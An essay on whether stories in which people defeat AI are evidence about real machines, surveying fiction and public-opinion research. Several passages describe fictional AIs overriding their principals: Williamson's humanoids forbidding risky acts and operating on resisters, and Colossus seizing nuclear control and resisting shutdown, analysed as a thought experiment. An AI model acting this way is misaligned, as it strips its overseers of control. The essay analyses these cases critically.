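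The large number of these stories adds little evidence, because their writers copied one another. *Star Trek* repeated the talked-to-death computer within a single year, and *Independence Day* set the pattern for later films with a virus in them. If each story counted separately, fifty happy endings would multiply the odds by 1.06 fifty times and raise the belief from 50% to about 95%. That calculation assumes that every writer looked into the matter independently. Fifty scripts that reuse one trick are not much better evidence than one script, just as fifty newspapers that reprint one agency's report give us only one witness.

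Writers who never saw each other's work still had to please the same sort of audience. After a few films, a viewer has learned that heroes nearly always win, so they expect the next victory whether or not real machines have the weakness it depends on. Another happy ending is therefore better evidence about film studios than about machines.

### Stories in which people lose

With the table's figures, one story in which people lose lowers the belief by ten points, while one in which they win raises it by about one and a half. An unexpected ending is more informative, but only if the writer chose it because of something true about machines. In some stories people do lose, and how those stories came to be written shows whether the writers chose the ending for that reason.

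In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services for free. Their purpose is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they pursue it so thoroughly that they forbid anything that might be dangerous and operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor, Sledge, who has been on the run from them, tries to exploit a weak point by aiming a beam at the distant planet they come from, but it fails. The humanoids then operate on him too, and he declares himself happy. The hero, a salesman of simpler robots, goes home and sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

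Williamson then expanded the story into a novel, which the same magazine, *Astounding Science Fiction*, serialized in 1948. Its editor, John W. Campbell, asked for a new ending, and in the longer version psychic powers defeat the robots. The outcome changed because an editor wanted it to, not because anyone had learned more about robots, so the revision is unusually direct evidence of dramatic pressure.

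Williamson linked the original ending to the atomic bomb, which had made people fear that well-meant inventions could turn out disastrously. He later traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid for him that she kept him in his crib too long. Both are good reasons to write a story about suffocating protection, but neither depends on knowledge of machines, so the humans' defeat is also weak evidence that real machines would win.

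In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), several attempts to defeat a computer all fail. The American government gives control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer sealed inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and starts giving orders. Its designer, Charles Forbin, persuades it to leave him unwatched at night with a colleague who pretends to be his mistress. The two do fall in love, but the relationship gives them only the privacy to plot. Programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has them shot. Technicians secretly replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, but Colossus has been watching and sets off two warheads as punishment. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and the film ends with him answering "Never!"

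Critics mostly liked the film, though one at the *Chicago Reader* complained that it lacked an effective ending. It cost about $2 million and took about $309,000 in the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked. That is weak evidence that audiences avoid films in which humans lose, since this one had no big stars and opened without publicity. D. F. Jones, who wrote the original novel, had the machine defeated in a sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), but Martians then arrive and demand half of the Earth's oxygen.

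So the pressure to let people win is strong but not irresistible. Stories in which people lose do get published and filmed, but in both of these cases a later instalment reversed the defeat.

### A story as an argument

The discussion so far has treated stories as testimony. A story can also contain an argument, which readers can check without trusting whoever makes it. Galileo's stones are the usual example. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so the assumption is wrong, and Galileo could know this without dropping anything. The philosopher John Norton holds that all such thought experiments are arguments. If he is right, a story that contains a thought experiment deserves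 as much belief as the argument does.

*With Folded Hands* contains one:

1. The humanoids must guard people from harm, and nothing limits this duty.
2. Almost everything people like to do carries some risk of harm.
3. The humanoids are powerful enough to stop people from doing it.
4. So they will stop people from doing almost everything.

The reasoning is sound for a machine built like that, but step 1 is questionable. The humanoids also have orders to obey, so the argument assumes that protecting people outranks obeying them. Humanoids with the opposite ranking would leave when a customer told them to. Williamson's premise is a useful warning about one way of writing a rule, and it would be just as useful if Sledge's beam had worked. *Colossus* makes a similar point, since if no enemy can switch off a defence computer, its owners can't either.

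A scriptwriter can change a story's ending at will, whereas Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies can't come out any other way without a contradiction. In *I, Mudd*, the android Norman collapses when he hears the liar paradox, while BOSS, the computer in *The Green Death*, responds to it by calling security. To judge which response is more realistic, we would need an argument about how computers work.

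Philosophers disagree about whether storytelling improves a thought experiment. *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) argues that it does, because a longer, moving narrative full of seemingly irrelevant details helps readers appreciate what would follow from an idea. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* objects that a good thought experiment has to exclude such details, so we should expect fiction to bias readers more. The first seems right about understanding an idea, and the second about judging it. A page about a man forbidden to do anything risky gives a better sense of life under the humanoids than the four steps above. But it does not make the humanoids any more likely, and a reader who has come to like Captain Kirk may overrate his arguments.

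The philosopher James Harold, writing about whether literature can give us knowledge, sets out the basic worry that the beliefs people pick up from novels usually have no evidence behind them. An argument in a novel escapes this worry because we can check its steps ourselves, but a fictional defeat usually has no steps to check.

### A story as a metaphor

Many scholars would say that it doesn't matter whether the endings are realistic, because fictional AI stands for something else. The political scientist Isabella Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, reads Skynet and the machine rulers of *The Matrix* as images of oppressive government, under which dissent is impossible. She points out that AI now easily takes over that role. People run the totalitarian world government in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but an AI called Indra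 runs it in the 2020 television version. She expects that in a film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* made today, an inscrutable AI would replace the court that prosecutes Josef K. without telling him why.

Hermann had earlier applied this approach to individual works in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), a post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. She read *Terminator* as a story about the wish for a saviour, *Ex Machina* as one about emancipation, and *Battlestar Galactica*, in which people may be androids without knowing it, as one about telling friends from enemies. She wrote that such stories need an almighty or magical AI, whereas real AI is a technical tool for jobs like translation and detecting cancer. That description of real AI fitted 2018 better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but her point about the stories does not depend on it.

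The approach works very well for the *Star Trek* episode *A Taste of Armageddon* (1967). A planet fights its war entirely by computer simulation, and the people whom the computer counts as casualties voluntarily walk into chambers that kill them. Kirk destroys the chambers and the computers. According to *Star Trek (1966-69)*, he objects only to putting the priorities of machines above those of people, not to technology itself, which he happily uses. The computers work as intended and have no hidden weakness. The episode is about a society that lets a procedure decide who dies, so whether a real war computer would have a backup doesn't matter to its point.

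*The Ultimate Computer* is harder to read this way. The same essay connects it with workers' fear that machines will replace them, but attributes the M-5's downfall to "the usual failings of computation", including a lack of intuition and an overly literal reading of its program. That explanation is a claim about computers, and the metaphor also depends on one, because a rigid computer is a good image of a rigid bureaucracy only for viewers who already think computers are rigid.

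When the metaphor defence succeeds, it protects the writer from criticism but gives the viewer no grounds for optimism. If Landru stands for a society that crushes individuality, its collapse is not evidence about AI. It isn't evidence that such societies collapse when a visitor points out their faults either, because that part is also fiction.

In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) argues that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity come from reading fiction literally, when fiction "makes no claim to facts". For example, Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control as they do in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. But Butler was joking. His characters argue for years over whether to spare a laundry mangle, then destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and he called the book's reasoning a "specious misuse of analogy".

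Heffernan is right that *Erewhon* is no evidence that machines will take control. But Turing also argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and the strength of those reasons doesn't depend on where he got the idea. Heffernan sometimes mixes fiction and fact herself. In her account of *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", hope returns at the end with love, tears and laughter, "none of which can be mechanically computed". A play can't show whether machines can compute these things.

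In *The Singularity Controversy*, a 2016 report for the London think tank Sapience Project, Amnon Eden found that sceptics often made the matching error of attacking film plots as if they were researchers' arguments. Some even attributed these plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from them. *The Matrix* is an easy target because its machines farm people for electricity, and Eden notes that a human body produces no more of it than a potato. The researchers he surveyed were mostly worried about an AI that is indifferent to people, so proving that human batteries make no sense does not answer their concern.

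## What people believe AI cannot do

The endings of these stories suggest that machines lack feeling and creativity, and that people will therefore keep an advantage over them. Many people say that AI lacks feeling or creativity, but it is much less clear that they expect it to lose as a result. Researchers have asked mostly about feeling and creativity, so their surveys give little evidence of how many people think a paradox would crash a computer or that every AI has an off switch.

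### Creativity and art

For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, people who develop or study AI for a living, in 2025. They asked, "Do you believe that AI/ML [machine learning] systems are capable of being creative?" On a five-point scale, 74% of the public and 32% of the practitioners chose the most negative answer. The averages were 1.50 for the public and 2.53 for practitioners, both below the midpoint of 3, so both groups leaned towards "no" on average. A separate question about whether AI is capable of generating art had similar results, with averages of 1.61 and 2.49.

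The 74% is not an estimate for any country. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and SurveySwap, a website for finding survey participants. Most respondents were European, and over half were between about 29 and 44 years old. The public group also had a negative view of AI in general, with 83% rating its present effect on society as negative and 56% seeing no area in which it does more good than harm. People who resent a technology may be reluctant to credit it with a quality they admire, whatever they think of its output.

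The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. "Capable of being creative" could refer to the systems of 2025 or to any AI that anyone might build. It could also mean producing ideas that readers find original, or having something in mind and wanting to express it. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any system that produces new ideas as creative, even if it builds them from its training text. So two people could agree about everything a chatbot does and still give opposite answers.

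### Three questions in one

Surveys about the limits of AI often blur three questions:

1. What can AI do today?
2. What could any AI ever do?
3. Would an AI do it with real feeling or meaning?

Someone might think that a chatbot already writes better sonnets than most people, and also that its sonnets aren't art because nobody meant anything by them.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating these questions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, the latter chosen to match the population in sex, age, ethnicity and politics. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with one's own perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. About half of each group answered a question about which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled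 person.

| Task | Public who said it requires subjective experience | AI researchers who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |
| Write a novel that reaches the *New York Times* best-seller list | 26% | 16% |
| Chat online without the other person realising it is an AI | 31% | 21% |
| Develop a new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Help run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
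| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Act as a judge and pass fair sentences | 61% | 33% |
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |

The 68% said that AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled therapist, not that AI could never be a therapist. Some of them may expect AI to have subjective experience one day. The public's median estimate was a 60% chance that such an AI would exist by 2100.

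Answers to the two questions about books depended heavily on how the task was described. Only 26% thought writing a best-seller required subjective experience, but 56% thought so of writing a book that made them "deeply empathize" with its characters. A best-seller is defined by its sales, while the second description mentions the reader's feelings, which can suggest that the author must have felt something too.

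Dreksler and colleagues also asked for the earliest year in which an AI would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities, and let people answer "never". Among the American public in 2024, 52% said AI would never have emotions, and 47% said it would never feel states such as pleasure or pain. Yet 59% thought AI already had intelligence, which the survey defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Only 40% of the AI researchers agreed.

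### Whether a machine without feeling would lose

Money and political influence are two routes to power. Three-quarters of the public said that an AI could accumulate vast wealth without subjective experience, and 61% said that one could help run a political campaign without it. Nobody asked them who would win a conflict between people and AI, but most evidently do not see a lack of feeling as much of a handicap.

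The public also does not seem to share the hope in *EPICAC* that a machine that learned to feel would be kinder to us. In the survey, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. A smaller share, 38%, agreed that such systems would be able to behave more morally towards people, and 24% disagreed. Some respondents may have thought that feeling could make a machine both more dangerous and more capable of moral behaviour.

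*Charting the AI perception gap*, by a team led by Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. The team asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, to rate how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they found 71 scenarios for the future of AI. The scenarios covered fields that included health care, art and warfare. The experts generally considered them more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, the German public thought it unlikely that AI would act with a sense of responsibility or improve people's relationships.

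American forecasts show a similar gap. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that, across 68 forecasts, experts on a forecasting panel predicted much faster progress than the public did. The gap alone does not show that the public is wrong, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to choose a career in it. Ratings of likelihood also reflect both what people think AI could do and what they think it would be allowed to do. A respondent could think that an AI would make an excellent judge and still rate the scenario unlikely because no parliament would allow it.

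### Which beliefs conflict with the evidence

People who believe that a task requires subjective experience, and that present AI has none, should expect present AI to fail at the task. This makes their belief about the task testable. In May 2024, the public's median estimate of the chance that any existing AI system had subjective experience was 5%.

AI programs can pass as human in online chat. In an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), participants exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. The 31% who thought a convincing chat required subjective experience must either give up that view or accept that GPT-4.5 had some. A longer conversation might have exposed the program.

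The evidence is weaker for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. The participants' symptoms fell further than those of people on a waiting list, but the study did not compare Therabot with a skilled therapist, and staff monitored the conversations. Readers also rate chatbots' written replies as more empathic than people's, though therapy involves much more than writing one good reply.

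Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had used to study American federal judges. The judges had favoured the more sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, much as law students had. The study tested one old model on one invented case, so it settles little. People could take the result as proof that a judge needs feelings or as proof of the opposite, depending partly on whether they think a fair judge should show mercy or apply the same law to everyone.

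Language models have beaten the average person on several tests of producing ideas that are new and that people find good. If that is what "creative" means, the evidence conflicts with the belief that AI cannot be creative at all. It fits well with the more careful belief that a crowd of people has more varied ideas than a crowd of chatbots.

Present evidence doesn't contradict the 52% who say that AI will never have emotions, because there is no accepted test for emotions. It doesn't support their claim either, because the failures of today's systems can't establish what every future machine will lack.

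The view that AI output isn't art, or that an AI friend isn't a friend, is a different kind of belief because it depends partly on definitions and values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about human extinction or jobs mostly differed over forecasts and causes. Definitions and values played a much larger part in disagreements about human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness among users. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that people want from a relationship, which no experiment on the users could settle. Podcast guests don't represent the public, but answers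 to survey questions about "art" or "friendship" also depend on what people mean by those words and what they value.

### Explanations that need no films

Turing suggested a motive for such beliefs in 1950. One of the objections to thinking machines that he listed, which he called "Heads in the Sand", holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing said that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer to be necessarily superior, because then they would be in no danger of losing their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought they needed consolation more than refutation.

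A wishful belief can still be true, so Turing's diagnosis doesn't refute the people who hold one. He also had a less insulting explanation for claims that no machine will ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He wrote that a person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines have to be like that. This is ordinary learning from experience, extended to a kind of machine that nobody has seen yet.

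Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found experimental support for something like the wish to stay special. They first identified attributes that people regard as shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and attributes that people regard as distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. Participants who had read about advances in AI then rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". (In computing the phrase has an older meaning, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.)

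The experiment measured what people consider essential to humanity, not what they think AI can do. But it suggests how belief in human uniqueness could survive any amount of progress in AI. If people define themselves by whatever machines still seem to lack, machines will always lack what is essentially human. Tom Holland's remark that creativity is safe because it is about emotions and the human experience may be an example, although an actor has other reasons to say so.

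Distrust of algorithms is another explanation. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. The distrust shrank when the researchers described a task as benefiting from measurement, or described algorithms as able to recognise emotion. This suggests people were judging algorithms by the type of task rather than by results.

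Some results contradict these beliefs, even for humour. Michael Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found that a simple computer program predicted which jokes someone would find funny more accurately than strangers, friends or spouses did. Participants still preferred recommendations from people, partly because they found it harder to understand how the program chose.

Research on how people perceive minds helps explain why the public grants AI intelligence and denies it emotion. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) had more than 2,000 volunteers compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot named Kismet, on 18 mental capacities. From the answers, the researchers identified two groups of capacities, which they called experience (such as hunger, fear, pain and joy) and agency (such as self-control, planning, memory and thought). Participants saw some agency but almost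 no experience in the robot, and a great deal of experience but very little agency in the baby.

In the study, recognising other people's emotions fell in the agency group, not with the emotions themselves. So people treat reading feelings and having them as separate abilities, a distinction the films tend to ignore. But the robot in the study was a 1990s machine with a movable face, and people might see a fluent chatbot differently.

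Most people can now also form an opinion by using AI themselves. Steve Fleming and Clara Colombatto (2024) found that about two-thirds of 300 Americans saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, and that frequent users were more inclined to think so. But frequent use may not have caused the belief, since people who already thought of ChatGPT as a kind of mind may have talked to it more. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's use of generative AI did not predict when they expected AI to have subjective experience, but AI researchers who used it more tended to expect this sooner. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes public scepticism about AI sentience as high but expects that it may weaken as systems get better at human-like conversation.

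Using a chatbot can also strengthen a belief in its limits. Many chatbots say they have no feelings, because their developers trained them to say so. Anyone who asks for a few poems may notice how alike they are. These are reasonable grounds for an opinion about a particular product, but they go out of date quickly. In May 2024, 18% of the American public sample had tried generative AI once or twice and then stopped, and another 10% had never used it. Anyone who has not tried it since then is judging AI by systems several generations old.

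## Whether stories produce these beliefs

Until chatbots became common, most people had met AI mainly in fiction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another American poll, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. But watching a film about a heartless computer doesn't necessarily change what people think about real ones.

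Psychologists have good evidence that fiction can change beliefs a little. They have much less evidence that films about AI do so, and hardly any about what people learn from the films' endings.

### How fiction can change a belief

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied absorption in a story, which they called transportation. Their participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fit the story, such as those about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. In one experiment, readers marked anything in the text that seemed false, and the more absorbed ones marked less. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference.

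Readers who become absorbed may already differ from those who don't, so these results alone don't show that absorption changes beliefs. In the last of their four experiments, with 258 people, Green and Brock therefore used different reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers adopted fewer of the story's beliefs. A plausible explanation is that people following a plot have little attention left to argue with it and little wish to do so.

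Fiction can also teach false facts. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave people short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false. A story might say in passing that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In a general knowledge test afterwards, readers gave some of the false answers they had just read, and often believed they had known them before the experiment. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2013) tested people's knowledge two weeks before the reading, and some people still repeated the stories' errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly.

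A story's influence on beliefs may grow with time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) gave about 80 students a story whose characters made true or false claims about the world or an unrelated story. The story influenced beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading. One explanation for this "sleeper effect" is that people remember a claim longer than they remember that it came from fiction.

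On average, stories have a modest effect on beliefs. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled experiments with more than 7,000 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding the beliefs it favoured. This means a randomly chosen person who received the story would hold the belief more strongly than one who did not about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if stories had no effect.

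Science fiction may influence beliefs less than realistic stories do. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) put the same kind of information in realistic and fantastic stories. People used information from both to answer questions about the real world, but used less from the fantastic stories. Readers may keep what they learn about an imaginary world separate from what they know about the real one.

Most of these experiments also tested claims that a character states outright or lessons that are easy to draw. When love defeats a computer on screen, no character has to say that machines can't understand love, and viewers may see only a satisfying end to the plot.

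### People who have seen many robots on screen

Sarah Kriz and colleagues (2010) analysed 12 American films and surveyed students about real robots, and so came close to asking whether films and audiences share a belief in human advantages. The robots in the films generally thought like people but lacked human social abilities, and the students expected much the same of real ones. Stories in which emotion defeats an AI rely on this contrast. The students could have learned it from films, or students and scriptwriters could both have picked it up elsewhere, for instance from using computers that calculate well but lack social abilities.

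Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes to robots on an 11-question scale. Those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (a correlation of −0.28), whether the films portrayed robots well or badly. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each weakly linked to warmer attitudes, and no film with threatening robots was significantly linked to colder ones.

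Nearly half of these people were visitors to a London screening of *Blade Runner* for which the audience dressed up. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction probably already like technology. The researchers also did not ask participants how recently they had seen the films or whether they had finished them. The study therefore cannot show that films changed anyone's attitude.

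In *Great Expectations?* (2019), Horstmann and Krämer asked more directly what robots can do. They first interviewed 13 students in Germany. Twelve said they did not expect social robots, which are built to interact with people, to have their own will or consciousness. Ten expected them to have no emotions, and eight expected no empathy, though six would have liked a robot to have it. Nine mentioned robot films, and seven mentioned fears of robots rising against humans.

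Horstmann and Krämer then surveyed 433 adults, most of them young and well educated. They reported which of 16 films and series they had seen and which of 25 fictional robots they remembered. They also rated statements about robots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statements that robots have human-like abilities, such as feeling pain, averaged 1.56, while those about machine-like abilities averaged 3.56.

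In this survey, people with more experience of robots, which came mostly from fiction and media reports, credited robots with more abilities. This is evidence against the idea that films teach viewers that machines lack human qualities, but it is weak because the overall measure of abilities reflected machine-like abilities much more than human-like ones.

Respondents who remembered more threatening robots also expected more strongly that real robots would become dangerous. All the contact with robots that the survey measured, in life and on screen, explained only about 5% of the variation in this expectation. The questions about films came first, so they may have reminded people of *The Terminator* before they answered the questions about danger. Horstmann and Krämer say that a survey taken at one time cannot establish causes.

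### Surveys that seem to disagree

Other surveys have asked Americans how much science fiction they watch and what they think of new technology. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) asked about weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee (2017) asked about fear of robots and AI, and Paul Brewer and colleagues (2022) about support for AI. A survey in February 2024 asked about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable), neither of which is possible yet. The details of the three earlier surveys come mainly from Pintér (2026), *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a review of research on science fiction and AI.

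| Survey | People asked | What went with watching more science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 American adults, 2013 | More opposition to autonomous weapons |
| Liang and Lee | 1,541 American adults, 2015 | More fear of robots and AI |
| Brewer and colleagues | A national panel of Americans | No clear difference in support for AI by itself |
| Survey of February 2024 | 1,015 American adults | More support for mind uploading and terraforming |

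Researchers describe Brewer and colleagues' result differently. Some cite it as showing a link between science fiction and support for AI. According to Pintér, watching science fiction did not predict support by itself. Viewers who also followed technology news supported AI more, while viewers who often talked about technology supported it less.

The findings disagree partly because the studies asked different questions. A person can want more AI research and still oppose a weapon that kills without orders. The choice of films also matters, since Young and Carpenter found more opposition to such weapons among viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* than among viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. But people who already distrust the military may choose darker films.

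Young and Carpenter's survey also included an experiment that addressed this problem for a small part of the question. They randomly varied how they described the weapons and whether they first prompted people to think about science fiction. Neither change made a significant difference by itself, but the link with viewing was stronger among people who got the prompt. Fiction may therefore affect opinions mainly when something reminds fans of it, which fits Yudkowsky's complaint that people recall films as if they were past events.

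The 2024 survey also measured absorption by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. More immersed viewers were more likely to support terraforming and to think that both terraforming and mind uploading would be developed. This fits Green and Brock's account, but immersion did not predict support for mind uploading. Following science news predicted all four attitudes, usually more strongly than science fiction did. Enthusiasm for technology could explain both the viewing and the attitudes.

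Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) combined focus groups with an online survey to compare how Americans see AI in entertainment and in reality. Their survey also found that watching science fiction was associated with attitudes to AI, but it is again hard to tell which came first.

Almost none of these surveys measured the belief that feeling or creativity gives people an advantage over AI. If happy endings reassured people, heavy viewers should have been less afraid, which fits badly with Liang and Lee's finding. Films that end well still spend most of their running time showing what the machine can do to people, and viewers may remember that part better than the ending.

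### Experiments with stories about robots

To find out whether a story changes beliefs, researchers have to decide at random who sees it. Appel, Krause and colleagues ran the best such experiment on a film about robots, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They showed 29 students *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film about a man who claims to have built a time machine. All of them then answered questions about service robots, and again about two weeks later.

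Participants who had watched the robot film had a clearer idea of how robots could help elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale. This is a large effect, more than one standard deviation. Two weeks later the difference was almost the same, at 0.97 points, whereas the effect in Appel and Richter's experiment grew over time.

The film did not make people more willing to use such robots. The difference was 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 later, both well within the range expected by chance. Appel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, because the film gave people a clearer idea of robots, people with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own values better, and those people were more willing to use one. But the experiment randomised only the film, so the later links are correlations between answers, and people who find robots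 easy to picture may already like them.

The clarity measure recorded whether people felt they understood robots, not whether they were right. The control film had no robots, so a documentary about care robots might have had the same effect as the story. Appel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it. Students who were more absorbed in their film were not more affected by it, though an experiment with 56 people could easily have missed a difference.

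Two other experiments changed opinions with shorter material. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) found that people who read a brief story about a robot thought it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. James Bingaman and colleagues (2021) presented AI to Americans as either social progress or a Pandora's box, using text and images that included film stills, which affected their views on whether to support AI or ban it. A frightening description with frightening pictures can therefore change answers given straight afterwards, but the experiment did not establish how much of the change comes from the films.

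Some studies look like experiments but lack a comparison. Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini (2024) surveyed 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Of these, 77% said that mechanisation would fundamentally transform the world by 2030. Nobody had asked them the same question beforehand, and there was no control group, so we can't tell whether the films influenced their answers.

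### What people do with films in conversation

Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger (2008) studied 20 British focus groups on new technologies such as genetically modified crops, and followed them with 45 interviews. People often mentioned science fiction, but many of these references were ironic, humorous or critical. They used films as shorthand for their worries.

Kitzinger (2010) argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for public fears of a technology lets them dismiss those fears without answering them. The same caution applies to belief in human advantages. A person who says that a chatbot cannot really sympathise may have good reasons, and attributing the belief to *Star Trek* does not answer them.

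The most recent interviews suggest that films influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in non-technical, non-scientific subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

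The students described bad futures easily, often by referring to a film. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and mostly involved robots doing housework. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it unprompted.

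Yet only two of the students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was completely unrealistic. Most believed films exaggerate real problems. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

The bad futures that Vicsek and Pinter describe include uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. The main themes do not include how the heroes win, but the researchers asked for a bad future, which leaves little room for a victory. Still, if people mostly remember that the machines took over, the trick that defeated them may have little effect on what people believe.

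In the 2021–22 interviews, students often assumed that AI would not be capable of genuine art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By the 2024–25 interviews, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into the arts. Films are unlikely to explain such a quick change, because the familiar ones had stayed the same. A more likely cause is that many of the later students had used ChatGPT or image generators.

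The two groups were different people, and neither is representative of Hungary, let alone other countries. Loakman and Lin's survey shows that the belief had not disappeared everywhere by 2025. But the Hungarian interviews suggest that some people stop believing AI can't do something once they see AI do it, even if stories helped to create that belief.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changed the way a fictional AI loses and then asked viewers what people can do that machines can't. Such an experiment would be expensive but not complicated. A studio would film one story about a dangerous AI, identical until the last ten minutes, with three endings:

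- **A human quality wins.** The AI fails to foresee that one character will sacrifice herself for another, and the sacrifice defeats it.
- **Something else wins.** The character makes the same sacrifice, which achieves nothing, and then engineers cut the power to the data centre.
- **The machine wins.** The AI foresees the sacrifice and uses it to beat the heroes.

Researchers would randomly assign viewers to an ending. If the ending matters, people who saw the sacrifice succeed should become more confident in a human advantage than people who saw the engineers succeed. Humans win in both versions, so a happy ending alone could not explain the difference. The version in which the machine wins would test whether a story can also weaken the belief. A fourth group could watch an unrelated film, to measure any effect of the story as a whole.

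The viewers would answer the same questions before the film, straight afterwards and a month later. The researchers would need to ask separately whether AI could ever have feelings, whether it could predict the behaviour of people who have them, and whether an AI without feelings would lose a conflict with people, because a film might change one answer without changing the others.

A more practical test would pay viewers a small amount for correctly predicting the results of real contests, such as whether a professional canvasser or an AI system raised more money for charity. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI raised more. If viewers of the successful sacrifice made worse predictions, that would show that the story had misled them.

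The questions before the film could reveal the study's purpose. To hide it, the researchers could include them in a long questionnaire on many subjects, given a week or more earlier. They could also skip the questions for half of the viewers and check whether the results differ. The month's delay matters because earlier research disagrees about whether effects last. Effects grew over two weeks in Appel and Richter's research on stories, stayed the same for the students who watched *Robot & Frank*, and mostly faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, which used conversations instead of stories.

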